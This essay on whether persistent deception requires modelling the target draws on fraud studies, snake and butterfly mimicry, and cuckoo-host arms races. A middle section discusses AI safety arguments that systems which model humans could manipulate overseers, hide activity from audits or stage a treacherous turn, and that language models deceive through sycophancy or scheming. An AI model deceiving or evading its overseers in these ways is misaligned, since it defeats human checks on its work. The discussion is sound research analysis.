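# Epistemic vigilance and whether deceiving wary targets requires tracking what they know

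## The argument that lasting deception needs a model of the target

Psychologists use the term "epistemic vigilance" for the mental and social means by which people check whether a claim and its source deserve trust. A vigilant person who has caught a trick once should be harder to fool with it again, so a trick that never changes should stop working. Some people conclude that anyone who deceives wary targets for long must keep track of what those targets know and suspect. If true, this would also apply to deceivers that aren't human. Here, the deceiver is the party whose signal misleads, and the target is the party it misleads. Neither word implies intent or awareness, so an insect, a mass mailing or a computer program can be a deceiver. AI safety researchers want to know whether a program could keep deceiving the people who supervise it without knowing much about people.

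In friend-in-need fraud, a parent gets a message from an unknown number. The sender claims to be their son or daughter, with a new phone and an urgent bill, and asks for money. Junger, Koning and colleagues (2023, *In their own words*) used a survey of 2,864 people in the Netherlands to estimate that 12.9% of the population encountered this fraud in 2020 and 1.6% lost money to it, or about one in eight of those who encountered it.

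Why did the others escape? Of 934 people who had seen through an attempted fraud of one kind or another, 69% said that they knew about fraud and recognised it. Some knew that their bank would never ask for details by text message; one wrote that the news had covered this way of scamming extensively. Only 15 people put their escape down to a bad experience of their own. So the knowledge that spoils a script seems to reach most people second-hand, and a script can go stale for somebody who has never received it. (These are explanations after the fact, from people who knew how the story ended, and "I could see it was fraud" is an easy thing to write afterwards.)

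### The steps of the argument

Generalised from scams to any deceiver and any target that learns, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Each use of a fixed exploit, meaning a deceptive signal or routine that stays the same whatever the target has learned, can give the target evidence that the signal is false.
2. A vigilant target learns from that evidence and responds to the signal less.
3. So the exploit stops paying.
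4. To go on deceiving that target, the deceiver has to fit its signals to what the target now knows.
5. Fitting signals to what a target knows takes a model of the target's knowledge: something inside the deceiver that stands for what the target knows and changes when the target learns.

It follows that a deceiver without such a model cannot deceive a vigilant target for long. This describes a con artist working on one rich widow fairly well, but it has some weaknesses as a general law.

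The argument depends heavily on the word "can" in step 1. Targets can't learn from a deception they never discover, and a late discovery gives the deceiver time. Junger and colleagues cite an earlier study that asked people to recall a lie and how they had found it out. People had caught 14.9% of the lies immediately and had taken more than a week to discover 39.7%. They couldn't report lies they still believed, so targets must be worse at detecting lies than these figures suggest.

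Step 3 assumes that the deceiver keeps meeting the same target, but a fraudster with a list of phone numbers does not. The next person on the list may well be naive, either because they have not yet met the deception or because they have forgotten it. People can forget even after explicit instruction. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* describes an experiment by Scheibe and colleagues (2014) with 895 people whom the US Postal Inspection Service had identified as fraud victims. Volunteers phoned them and either warned them about the scam they would later be tested with, warned them about a different scam, or asked what they liked on television. Two or four weeks later, the same people got a mock scam call. Both warnings made them less likely to go along with it. The warning about the same scam produced more flat refusals, but its effect weakened over time, while the effect of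 the other warning did not.

The move from step 4 to step 5 relies on an ambiguity in the word "fit". A signal can fit what the target knows because somebody worked out what the target knows, or because many signals were sent and only the fitting ones stayed in use. Suppose a fraudster sends ten wordings of the friend-in-need message, drops the nine that earn least, and makes ten small variations on the remaining one. As recipients learn to distrust one story, its earnings fall and another story replaces it. The messages adapt to what recipients know, although the process records only earnings and nothing in it represents that knowledge. A defender of the argument could answer that the record of earnings is itself a model, since it changes when recipients learn. But if that counts, almost any process with feedback has a model of its target, and the conclusion is true but uninteresting.

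### Four grades of tracking

So it matters how, exactly, a deception depends on its target. The friend-in-need script can take four forms.

In the simplest scams, the fraudster sends the same message to every number on a list, which is a fixed exploit. A Batesian mimic, a harmless species that resembles a dangerous one, is in the same position, because an individual insect cannot change its markings when a bird learns to tell the two species apart.

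The fraudster with ten wordings practises feedback adaptation: changing a deception according to what has worked, with no representation of why it worked.

A deceiver is tracking knowledge once the deception depends on what a particular target has seen, heard or come to believe. Suppose the fraudster finds the daughter's holiday photographs from Lisbon online, sees that her mother has commented on them, and writes to the mother about a phone stolen in Lisbon. If the mother hadn't known about the trip, he would have left Lisbon out. Knowledge tracking takes more than having facts about the target. In the Dutch survey, 27.9% of those who escaped had spotted a mistake of fact, such as a message from a "child" to somebody without children, or from a bank where they had no account. Junger and colleagues remark that fraudsters could remove such mistakes with a little effort. To do so, a fraudster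 would need only a better database. Another 7.1% relied on private knowledge of the person the fraudster was impersonating ("My father would never do that"). The researchers doubt that attackers could easily get round this even with much more information.

In suspicion tracking, the deception depends on what the target believes about the deceiver's honesty or intentions. Suppose the mother writes back, "Is this really you?" The fraudster sees that she suspects a scam, so he praises her for being careful and mentions the name of the family dog. He is now responding to her doubt about him, whereas his Lisbon message relied only on what she knew about her daughter.

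A single message usually won't show which of these produced it. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. It defines deception as output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs, with no mention of intent, and gives the example of a model telling a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack the information and produce a plausible sentence. It may have mixed evidence and agree with the user anyway, because human raters rewarded agreement during its training. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief serves. The sentence is the same in all three cases, so finding the grade requires changing what the target knows, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the deception changes too.

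Sycophancy, a model's agreement with a user's mistaken opinion, shows that the grades can overlap. Shi and colleagues classify most present sycophancy as a side effect of training. It resembles feedback adaptation in that users approved more when the model agreed, so training strengthened agreement. But the finished model's answer depends on what the user seems to believe, so blind feedback can produce a thin sort of knowledge tracking. When a model selects output to advance an objective, Shi and colleagues predict that researchers who look inside it will find more, including a representation of the recipient's beliefs and of the value of misrepresenting things to them.

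Psychologists call the full human ability to model others theory of mind. It consists of attributing beliefs, desires and knowledge to them. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe the standard test, the false-belief task, which Wimmer and a colleague introduced in 1983. A child watches somebody put an object in one place and leave. The object is then moved, and the child has to say where the person will look for it on returning. A child who names the first place understands that the person now has a false belief. Children acquire this understanding between about four and six.

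Belief attributions can be nested. "She thinks her daughter wrote this" is first-order, and "She thinks that I think she is rich" is second-order. Tests of second-order attribution ask the subject to judge what one character believes about another character's belief. A person tracking suspicion normally uses second-order attribution, because the mother's suspicion is a belief about what the fraudster intends. But a fraudster could follow the rule "if they ask who you are, mention a pet" without thinking about anybody's mind. They could also track what each target knows this way, by keeping a spreadsheet of who has already received which story.

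Keller and Eisenmann repeat an argument from the 1983 paper that to deceive on purpose, an agent must have the target's false belief as a sub-goal in its own plan, and so must understand that others can believe falsely. That seems right about deceiving on purpose, but it doesn't apply to a deceiver without purposes, and it would hold even for a lie that lasted ten seconds. The numbered argument is about how long a deception lasts, so its own steps must support it.

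### Why AI researchers care

In the 2019 post *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant, two researchers connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, urged the field to put more work into AI systems that do not model humans. They used "human models" to mean anything a system learns about what people value or approve of, as well as imitations of human thinking and behaviour. Their main reason was that such models undermine our ability to check the system's work.

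Kumar and Garrabrant ask the reader to imagine an AI system designing the mass transit network for a new city. The developers first run it on made-up city data in an isolated test environment, and it produces sensible-looking designs with supporting arguments and metrics. Kumar and Garrabrant say that whether the developers should now trust it with the real city depends on whether it models humans. If it knows only about transport, a design that looks good to people probably looks good because it is good. If it also knows what people approve of, the design may look good because the system used that knowledge. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one candidate design in ten is good, and that every good one looks good to the auditors. If one bad design in twenty gets past them, a design that passes is good with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 69%. If the system has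 learned what the auditors like, and half of its bad designs pass, that probability falls to about 18%.

Kumar and Garrabrant put this in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one thing from another. Modelling humans raises the mutual information between a system's output and the human judgement meant to check it, so the check is no longer independent. They compare this to an exam, where marks reflect knowledge if the student studied the material, but may mostly reflect skill at passing if the student worked through past papers.

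They concede that leaving out models of humans does not remove the problem. Developers who catch a bad design will alter the system and run it again, and over many rounds this favours versions whose faults the audit misses. They call this outer-loop optimisation and consider it weaker and less worrying than a system that uses its own knowledge of people while it works. It is also a case of feedback adaptation, in which the developers supply the feedback unintentionally.

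The same reasoning applies to behaviour that nobody planned to audit. A system can hide activity from its overseers, or manipulate them, much more easily if it has a good psychological model of them, because it can then infer what mistakes they will make and what they will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space", so a bug could turn a system that models humans into one that manipulates them.

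A commenter on the post thought this sounded like magical thinking. Suppose a data scientist in a police department wants to fit a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, to past cases to predict which crimes detectives will solve. Should anybody stop the project because the formula is too close to a program that plans the perfect crime? The example is an argument against treating closeness alone as dangerous. The formula contains knowledge a criminal would find useful, but it is harmless because it has no aims and takes no actions. The example is a weaker objection to the worry about adding such knowledge to a system that already plans and acts.

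In a later conversation with Rohin Shah, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, which Bensinger (2021) published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*, Garrabrant explained that he cared most about closeness as it appears to an observer. He thought that with twenty years of effort, people might learn to look inside a system and tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about humans. But he had no hope of telling thoughts about humans that serve the task from thoughts about how to manipulate people. So a ban on all human modelling might be enforceable, while a ban on manipulation alone might not be. The police formula does not count against this version of the argument.

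Shah agreed that some tasks bring a system nearer to manipulation than others, and he was happy to steer AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. But he doubted that a plan with very little human modelling could succeed. Such systems would struggle with many useful tasks, since learning to reason from people is far easier than discovering reasoning from scratch. They would also be hard to oversee, because when people judge how a system reached its answer as well as the answer itself, the system learns about people from their judgements. Garrabrant had raised this as a drawback of oversight, and Shah said that he had not appreciated it before. Shah still preferred oversight, since he thought that doing it well could cut the risk a great deal, and he rated plans that used it "many orders of magnitude more likely to work", where "many" meant more than two. Garrabrant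 did not claim that his route was safer, but he thought the two routes carried different kinds of risk and that hardly anybody was studying his.

The numbered argument, if sound, would considerably strengthen Garrabrant's side. Kumar and Garrabrant claim only that manipulation is easier with a human model and that approval is better evidence without one. The numbered argument would imply that a system without human models could not deceive people for long, whatever its aims and however good it was at physics. Developers could then get some safety from controlling a system's knowledge, even if they had failed to control its aims. But this conclusion depends on the argument's doubtful steps. Overseers may fail to notice the deception, new staff may replace those who had learned from it, and repeated auditing and debugging may adapt the system in ways it could not adapt itself.

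Shah made the same argument briefly in the conversation while discussing the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop. He said a system that knows nothing about people will not manage this, because it requires a model of them. He mostly accepted this argument for systems somewhat smarter than humans, but not for much smarter ones, because a system that wants resources has a reason to learn about the world, including people, and might do so very quickly.

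The guarantee doesn't cover most of today's language models, because they learn from enormous amounts of human-written text. Kumar and Garrabrant named training on human text and video as a likely way for models of humans to arise unintentionally.

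## Why a harmless mimic's protection falls as mimics become common

The scarlet kingsnake of the southeastern United States is harmless, but its red, yellow and black rings resemble those of the eastern coral snake, whose venom can kill. Predators that avoid the coral snake tend to avoid the kingsnake too. Biologists call this Batesian mimicry, after Henry Bates, the naturalist who proposed it in 1862. The dangerous or foul-tasting species is the model (not a mental model of the target), and the harmless species is the mimic. The kingsnake's rings are a fixed exploit, while its predators do learn, some within their own lives and others only through natural selection over many generations. If step 3 of the numbered argument is right, the rings should have stopped protecting the kingsnake long ago.

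### When an attack pays

Suppose that a predator meets a ringed snake and cannot tell which species it is. Let p be the share of mimics among all the look-alikes it meets, models included. Eating a mimic brings a gain of b, biting a model costs c, and walking away brings nothing. On average, an attack is worth

p × b − (1 − p) × c

which is positive when p is greater than c / (b + c).

If a meal benefits the predator by 1 and a bad bite harms it by 3, the predator should leave every ringed snake alone until more than three in four are harmless. If a bad bite harms it by only 0.5, perhaps because the model merely tastes bitter, mimics lose their protection once they make up more than a third of the ringed snakes.

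With a cost of 3, the predator in this calculation would do best to avoid all ringed snakes even if it knew that exactly 70% of them were harmless. It would lose a meal each time it met a kingsnake, but learning more about the overall numbers would not change its behaviour. Step 2 therefore needs a condition, because evidence of deception makes a target respond less only if the truth, once learned, makes it worthwhile to ignore the signal.

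The threshold also depends on what other prey is available. If a predator could spend the same time catching other prey worth T, attacking a ringed snake is the better choice only when p is greater than (c + T) / (b + c). With b = 1 and c = 0.5, raising T from 0 to 0.5 raises the threshold from one third to two thirds. If other prey is worth as much as a mimic, no share of mimics is high enough to justify the risk.

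### Why protection fades gradually

A predator that knew p, b and c would spare every look-alike below the threshold and attack every one above it. Real predators have to find out by biting, and they forget. Honma, Takakura and Nishida (2008), in *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry*, describe an early and very simple account of this by Huheey. His predator bites a model, refuses the next n − 1 look-alikes, and then starts trying them again. The nastier the model, the larger n is. On average, the predator makes 1 / (1 − p) attacks up to and including the one that hits a model, so the fraction of look-alikes that it attacks is 1 / (1 + (n − 1)(1 − p)). For two values of n this gives:

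| Share of mimics among look-alikes | Share the predator attacks if it refuses 9 after a bad bite | Share it attacks if it refuses 49 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 2% |
| 50% | 18% | 4% |
| 75% | 31% | 8% |
| 90% | 53% | 17% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Attacks on mimics rise slowly while models are common and quickly once models are scarce. If the model is very unpleasant, most mimics stay safe even when they outnumber models nine to one, but losing the few remaining models would then raise attacks sharply.

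Critics of Huheey objected that memories fade with time, whereas his predator's memory depended only on how many look-alikes it had met. Honma and colleagues simulated 5,000 predators for 1,000 time steps each. Each predator revises its estimate of the look-alikes' food value whenever it eats one. The estimate rises again as time passes without another such meal, and the predator attacks only when the estimate is at least as high as the value of its other food. Because the predators forget, they never stop attacking permanently.

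One of their results counts against describing mimicry purely in terms of p. When other food was plentiful, adding mimics did not raise the risk to the model, and what mattered was the number of models, not their ratio to mimics. This fits the threshold that includes T, since a predator with plenty of other food has little reason to risk attacking a ringed snake. The share of mimics should matter most to hungry predators.

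### Experiments with worms, snakes and people

In an experiment published in 1960, Brower offered caged starlings mealworms, some treated to taste bad and others palatable but similar in appearance. The birds ate more of the palatable mimics as the share of unpalatable models fell. A similar experiment with toads and frogs, which ate honeybee prey, suggested the same pattern.

Researchers can't set the proportion of mimics in the wild, but a mimic sometimes lives where its model does not. Pfennig, Harcombe and Pfennig used this to test the theory in the Carolinas and Arizona in *Coral snake mimics are protected only when they occur with their model* (2001). At each site they left three modelling-clay snakes: one with kingsnake rings, one with the same colours in lengthwise stripes, and one plain brown. They included the striped snake in case predators avoided bright colours whatever the pattern.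 After a month the team collected the snakes, and a researcher who didn't know where each had lain scored the attacks. If predators ignored pattern, about a third of the attacks would fall on the ringed snakes. According to Endeavors, a University of North Carolina research magazine, ringed snakes received about 13% of the attacks in the parts of Arizona where coral snakes live. Outside the coral snake's range, they received about 50% in Arizona and 65% in North Carolina.

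The last two figures are well above a third. Where no dangerous snake has the rings, they seem to attract predators, so the kingsnake would be safer if it were brown. In one Arizona mountain range, predators at sites within about three miles of each other treated the rings differently, depending on whether coral snakes lived at the site.

This experiment compares places with models to places without any, so it provides little evidence about the proportions in between. It also probably measures inherited wariness more than individual learning. Other researchers had found that some predators avoid the coral snake's pattern from birth, and David Pfennig pointed out to the magazine that a predator cannot learn from a mistake that kills it. If the wariness is inherited, it changes over generations as the predator population evolves.

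In *Mimicry on the edge*, Harper and Pfennig (2007) studied places where the model is present but scarce. Coral snakes are rare in southern North Carolina, at the edge of their range. From museum and published records, the researchers estimated an average of 0.43 coral snakes per kingsnake in North Carolina and 2.61 in Florida, though collectors' records are only a rough guide to how many snakes there are. The researchers put out 300 clay snakes in each state. A third were close copies of the coral snake, a third cruder copies with more red and less black, and a third brown.

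In North Carolina, predators attacked 21 of the snakes. On average, close copies received 12.5% of the attacks, crude copies 41% and brown snakes 47%. So predators at the edge of the range avoided only accurate mimics. In Florida, close and crude copies received equal shares, as the theory predicts where a mistake is more likely to be fatal. But the nine attacks there were too few for a useful statistical test, and none was on a brown snake, so they give no sign that predators avoided rings at all. Real snakes provide better evidence. Florida's kingsnakes resemble the local coral snakes less closely than North Carolina's do, and vary more among themselves, as expected if predators in Florida were less strict.

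*Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics* (Pike and Burman, 2023) used people as predators because the penalty for a mistake is hard to vary in wild animals. Thirty staff and students at the University of Lincoln saw 30 patterns of blue and yellow pixels, one at a time, and chose whether to attack each. In a model, each pixel was equally likely to be blue or yellow, while mimics could be much bluer or much yellower. Attacking a mimic won a point. Attacking a model lost a point and set off a wristband, which gave some players a mild electric shock and others a vibration. Both groups were about equally good at avoiding the models, but the mimics that escaped in the shock group were less accurate copies, by about 5.6 percentage points in the share of blue pixels. The harsher penalty made players more cautious about anything that looked roughly like a model.

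Unlike birds, these players had studied labelled examples and knew the rules. The evidence from animals is weaker. In one experiment with great tits, mimics of strongly bitter prey survived somewhat better than mimics of mildly bitter prey, but the difference was not statistically significant. A study of salamanders found no relation between how toxic a model was and how closely its mimics matched it. Pike and Burman suggest that the penalties in such studies may have been too mild, since birds will put up with bitter food.

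### When the model dies out

If the model disappears, every look-alike is a mimic, and a predator gains by attacking however large c used to be, unless better food is available. Mimicry should then break down. Akcali and Pfennig (2014), in *Rapid evolution of mimicry following local model extinction*, found the opposite in the short run. In the Sandhills, an area of pine savannah in North Carolina, coral snakes were always rare, and nobody has collected one since 1960. The researchers measured how much of the back was red and how much black in 27 kingsnakes collected there between the 1970s and the 2010s, and compared them with the five Sandhills coral snakes in museums. The later kingsnakes were more like coral snakes than the earlier ones. If nothing had changed, a trend this strong would turn up by chance about 1.4% of the time. Neither 23 kingsnakes from the Florida panhandle, where coral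 snakes are still common, nor 82 corn snakes from the Sandhills, which are not mimics, showed a significant change. The trend therefore doesn't look like a general shift in the colours of local snakes.

Akcali and Pfennig explain the kingsnakes' mimicry by the unequal consequences of predators' mistakes. Before 1960, a predator that mistook a coral snake for a kingsnake could die, while one that made the reverse mistake missed only a meal. Predators with a strong aversion to the pattern therefore left more offspring. Because coral snakes were rare in the Sandhills, those predators would still risk attacking a poor copy, which kept removing the least accurate kingsnakes. Only a few generations of predators have lived since 1960, and the aversion remains even though the danger is gone. Akcali and Pfennig expect the mimicry to break down eventually.

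The sample is small and includes no kingsnakes from before the extinction. Nobody recorded attacks over those decades, so the predators' role is inferred from experiments with clay snakes. But the explanation is plausible, and it suggests that a target may be slow to learn that a signal is no longer reliable. The danger of attacking a venomous snake protects the mimic while the model is alive, and it also discourages predators from attacking ringed snakes after the model is gone. A predator that avoids every ringed snake never discovers that all of them are now safe to eat.

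### Does mimicry collapse?

The theory usually predicts that the threshold limits how common mimics become, not that mimicry collapses once they pass it. Above the threshold, predators eat more mimics, the mimics' share falls, and their protection recovers. Biologists call this frequency dependence, which means that the success of a signal changes with how common it is. The number of mimics that can be protected depends on both the threshold and the number of models. If predators start attacking at p = 0.75, 100 models can protect 300 mimics, but if they start at one third, 100 models can protect only 50.

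In *Papilio polytes*, a swallowtail butterfly found on Japan's Ryukyu Islands, some females resemble an unpalatable butterfly, *Pachliopta aristolochiae*, and the others look like the males. If mimicry were always better, every female should be a mimic by now. On the frequency-dependent account, mimetic females increase only until the two forms do equally well, so their share should be higher where *P. aristolochiae* is more abundant.

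Tsurui‐Sato, Sato and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence for frequency‐dependent selection maintaining polymorphism in the Batesian mimic Papilio polytes*, counted the mimic and its model on the islands between 2014 and 2017. Across the five islands with enough data, the share of mimics among females rose with the abundance of the model. The more two islands differed in the model's abundance, the more they differed in the share of mimics, with a correlation of about 0.9 whether the researchers controlled for distance, genetic difference or climate. An older way of measuring the model's abundance gave 0.70 to 0.77. Five islands make only ten pairs, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but a 1982 survey of seven islands had found the same pattern. On Miyako, the share of mimics rose quickly between 1975 and 1989, after the model had settled there. When Sato, Tsurui‐Sato and colleagues (2020),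 in *Population genetic structure and evolution of Batesian mimicry in Papilio polytes*, repeated the analysis with much more genetic data, from 93 butterflies, the link with the model's abundance held.

Rare forms can have an advantage without mimicry. Falk, Webster and Rubenstein (2026), in *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms*, discuss female damselflies that look like males and may escape unwanted mating that way. That would be deception, and it would work only while such females were rare relative to real males. But males may instead learn to look for whichever female form is common, and then any rare form would benefit, regardless of its appearance. The two accounts make different predictions because the number of real males matters only under mimicry. The butterfly study passes this kind of test because its researchers counted the models.

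Mimicry can still fail locally. *Frequency dependence shapes the adaptive landscape of imperfect Batesian mimicry* describes an experiment with artificial copies of two *Adelpha* butterflies, a probably defended model and its imperfect mimic. In Ecuador, where the model is much more common, predators avoided both equally. In Costa Rica, where the two are about equally common, predators attacked the mimic more readily. They could evidently tell the two apart, so the mimic lost its protection while the model's signal still worked. In kingsnakes, the pattern itself breaks down only outside the coral snake's range, as in northern North Carolina, where Harper and Pfennig report that the resemblance has begun to deteriorate.

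### How a fixed exploit can last

A fixed deceptive signal can therefore keep working on targets that learn, without the deceiver tracking anything about them, if it stays rare relative to the honest signal it copies or if wrongly ignoring that signal would badly harm the target. Cuckoo hosts risk this harm because a bird that throws out a suspicious egg may be destroying its own.

Inexperienced targets can also keep a deception working, but only if their untaught response is the one the deceiver needs. A young bird that has to learn by biting is bad for a mimic, since it will eat several mimics before a bad experience with a model deters it. A young predator born with an aversion to coral snakes helps their harmless mimics because it avoids them without having to learn. Spammers also profit from a supply of newcomers.

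The friend-in-need message from the Dutch survey also works by making a mistake dangerous. A parent who ignores it risks abandoning a child in trouble, so answering could make sense even if most such messages were fraudulent. But unlike a wild predator, the parent can ring the child's old number. With such a quick check, the target no longer has to choose between believing every look-alike and dismissing them all, and a deceiver that depends on the risk of that choice loses most of its protection.

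## How cuckoos keep fooling hosts that learn and evolve defences

A predator fooled by the kingsnake's false rings loses a meal, but the hosts of brood parasites can lose a whole brood. These parasites lay their eggs in others' nests and leave the owners to raise the young. When a common cuckoo hatches in a reed warbler's nest, the chick, still naked and blind, pushes out the warblers' own eggs and young. The warblers then feed it for about five weeks. Selection therefore favours hosts that resist cuckoos, and their resistance favours cuckoos that can get past it. Biologists call such mutual evolution coevolution, or an arms race when each side's improvement leads the other side to improve.

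Cuckoos are therefore a harder test of the numbered argument than snakes are. Their hosts learn within their lifetimes and evolve over generations, yet cuckoos still fool them.

### Getting the egg into the nest

According to *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999), a female common cuckoo arrives at the nest in the late afternoon, while the hosts are still producing their clutch. She takes out one of their eggs, lays one of her own and leaves, all in under ten seconds. Davies and Michael Brooke tested what this routine achieves by putting model cuckoo eggs into reed warbler nests. Warblers threw out even well-matched eggs that appeared before they had laid any themselves. They also rejected more of the eggs added at dawn, when warblers lay and are likely to be at the nest, than of those added in the afternoon.

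Reed warblers are also more likely to reject an egg after seeing a cuckoo at the nest. Thorogood and Davies (2013), in *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses*, report experiments at Wicken Fen, a wetland in eastern England. In 1985 and 1986, warblers there rejected 1 of 25 well-matched model eggs when no cuckoo had appeared, but 9 of 23 when they had just found a model cuckoo at the nest.

Warblers can also mob a cuckoo, which means approaching it, calling and sometimes attacking. But cuckoos look like sparrowhawks, which eat adult warblers, so a warbler that mistakes a hawk for a cuckoo may die. The noise of mobbing also attracts cuckoos, according to *Host alarm calls attract the unwanted attention*, a study of great reed warblers in Hungary. *Female Cuckoo Calls Deceive Their Hosts by Evoking Nest-Leaving Behavior* reports that the female cuckoo's call makes hosts leave the nest.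 Some cuckoos don't rely on stealth. *Fatal mobbing and attack of the common cuckoo by its warbler hosts* cites many video recordings of cuckoos forcing their way onto nests while the hosts attacked them, though great reed warblers sometimes kill cuckoos.

Like the people in the Dutch fraud survey, warblers can learn about a deception from others. In experiments that Davies ran with Welbergen and later with Thorogood, about 30% more pairs mobbed a model cuckoo after watching their neighbours mob one. *Combining personal with social information facilitates host defences* describes a later test in which researchers put wooden models of a cuckoo or a harmless parrot beside a pair's own nest, on a neighbour's territory less than 40 metres away, or both. The combination of a cuckoo at the pair's own nest and one next door strengthened the hosts' defences. A cuckoo that one pair notices may therefore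 face stronger defences at several nests, which gives it a reason to be secretive.

Some cuckoos are grey, like a sparrowhawk, and others are rufous, like a kestrel. *Color plumage polymorphism and predator mimicry in brood parasites* reports that great reed warblers shown models of these birds distinguished grey cuckoos from sparrowhawks, but not rufous cuckoos from kestrels. They attacked cuckoos of both colours, though grey ones more often. As with the damselflies, the rarer colour may have a further advantage if warblers that watch their neighbours mob a cuckoo of one colour become warier only of that colour.

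### Forging the egg

Once the cuckoo's egg is in the nest, the host can compare it with its own. Davies explains that hosts learn what their own eggs look like and reject eggs that differ in colour, spotting or size. The better the cuckoo's egg matches, the more often hosts make mistakes.

Davies and his colleagues worked out what a mistake costs a reed warbler. An average clutch has four eggs, and a cuckoo leaves three of them. A warbler that tries to remove a well-matched cuckoo egg picks the wrong egg in 30% of cases, and then the cuckoo hatches and destroys the brood. In the other 70% it removes the right egg but cracks half an egg of its own on average. It therefore keeps 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 eggs. In a nest with no cuckoo egg, the same warbler wrongly throws out 1.2 of its own eggs in 30% of cases. The average number of its own eggs that a warbler keeps is then:

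| | No cuckoo egg in the nest | Cuckoo egg in the nest |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every egg | 4 | 0 |
| Tries to reject the odd one | 3.6 | 1.75 |

If q is the share of nests that contain a cuckoo egg, accepting every egg yields 4(1 − q) eggs and rejecting yields 3.6(1 − q) + 1.75q. A warbler therefore does better to accept when q is below about 19%, much as a predator does better to leave every ringed snake alone when mimics are below the attack threshold. Across Britain, cuckoos parasitised about 6% of reed warbler nests, and warblers accepted 81% of real cuckoo eggs.

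Mimicry also makes checking less worthwhile, and it doesn't have to be perfect to leave hosts better off not checking. Suppose a closer match raised the error rate from 30% to 50% and left everything else the same. The parasitism rate above which checking is worthwhile would rise to about 32%, so warblers in a population where cuckoos parasitised a quarter of nests would now do better to stop checking.

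The best response to a suspicious egg depends on how common cuckoos are, so a host that can adjust should do better than one that always rejects or always accepts. Reed warblers adjust. At Wicken Fen, cuckoos parasitised 24% of nests in 1985 and 1% in 2012. Over this period, Thorogood and Davies put model eggs that looked nothing like a warbler's into nests. The warblers rejected 31 of 42 in 1985 and 1986, 32 of 126 in 1997, and 11 of 59 in 2012. In the 1980s, 96% of pairs mobbed a model cuckoo, but by 2012 fewer than half did. They mobbed models of jays, which raid nests, about as often as before, so they hadn't simply become less aggressive.

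Thorogood and Davies doubt that genetic change explains much of the decline in egg rejection. An earlier calculation showed that the decline was too fast for that, and rejection already varied as much with local risk in a single year as it changed across the whole population in three decades. More of the warblers had probably also never learned that cuckoos were a threat, which may be why, by 2012, a model cuckoo at the nest no longer made them more likely to reject a well-matched egg. A host population that lowers its defences in this way is vulnerable again if cuckoos return.

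### Egg signatures

Some hosts have evolved more varied eggs, which are harder to mimic. Each female tawny-flanked prinia, a small African warbler, lays eggs with her own combination of colour and pattern, which researchers compare to a signature. The cuckoo finch lays in prinia nests, but its egg is a poor match for most clutches because no egg can resemble every signature in the population.

Spottiswoode and Stevens, in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, put foreign eggs into 125 prinia nests, and the prinias rejected 63. Even birds that can compare a foreign egg with the signature on their own eggs therefore accept many foreign eggs. Differences in colour and pattern accounted for about 27% of the variation in the prinias' responses, leaving most of it unexplained.

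If cuckoo finches' eggs evolve to look more like prinias' eggs, prinias whose eggs look less like the finches' should have an advantage, a process called chase-away evolution. In *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system*, Dixit, Lund and colleagues (2023) looked for this process in photographs of 414 prinia and 162 cuckoo finch eggs laid in Zambia between 1970 and 2020. They scored the complexity of each egg's pattern with a measure they had designed to predict which eggs prinias reject. Prinia eggs have more complex patterns, so finch eggs should evolve towards greater complexity, and prinia eggs should too, to stay ahead.

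Complexity rose in both species by roughly half a percent a year, and the resemblance between them hardly changed. A statistical classifier that used only complexity assigned 72% of the older eggs and 70% of the recent ones to the right species, where guessing would give 50%. Dixit and colleagues found no significant difference in how fast the two species changed, but the best estimate is that the finches changed slightly faster, and one version of the confidence interval only just includes zero, so the finches may be slowly catching up. The data are also correlational. Dixit and colleagues think predators and climate are unlikely to be the cause, since the main predators at the site are snakes that hunt mostly by smell and heat, and warming should favour fewer markings.

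Prinia eggs carry fine scribbled lines that cuckoo finch eggs never have. In *Combined measures of mimetic fidelity explain imperfect mimicry*, researchers painted scribbles onto cuckoo finch eggs and put them into prinia nests, and the prinias rejected them as often as eggs without scribbles. A human can sort the eggs by this feature at a glance, but prinias don't use it, so selection doesn't push the finches to copy it. Mimicry can also be almost perfect and still fail. The African cuckoo's eggs are, as a population, nearly indistinguishable from those of its host, the fork-tailed drongo. But drongo eggs vary from female to female, and *When perfection isn't enough* reports that this variation, together with egg rejection, is a highly effective defence.

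### Why warblers feed an enormous chick

The young common cuckoo has a brighter, redder mouth than a warbler chick and grows to six times its host's weight. Yet warblers that throw out a slightly odd egg never reject the cuckoo chick.

Lotem's *Learning to recognize nestlings is maladaptive for cuckoo Cuculus canorus hosts* (1993) offers an explanation for why hosts don't learn to recognise their own chicks. Suppose that hosts learn by imprinting, treating whatever they find in their first nest as their own. For eggs, this is fairly safe. A young warbler with a cuckoo egg in its first clutch also sees its own eggs, so it learns both kinds and accepts both later. But if a cuckoo hatches in that first nest, the warbler sees no other chick there. It would learn that its young look like cuckoos and reject its own chicks for the rest of its life.

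A simplified calculation shows how bad this is. Let q be the chance that a cuckoo takes over any given brood, and let s be what a host saves by rejecting a cuckoo chick, as a share of a normal brood's value. With probability 1 − q, the host imprints correctly, and in each later brood it saves s with probability q. With probability q, it imprints on a cuckoo, and in each later brood it loses its own chicks with probability 1 − q. Compared with accepting every chick, learning therefore changes the host's success in each later brood by

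q(1 − q)(s − 1)

This is negative whenever s is less than 1, however common cuckoos are. By the time the chick is alone in the nest, the host's brood is already dead, so rejecting it saves only time and effort and perhaps allows another breeding attempt. That is unlikely to be worth more than a whole brood.

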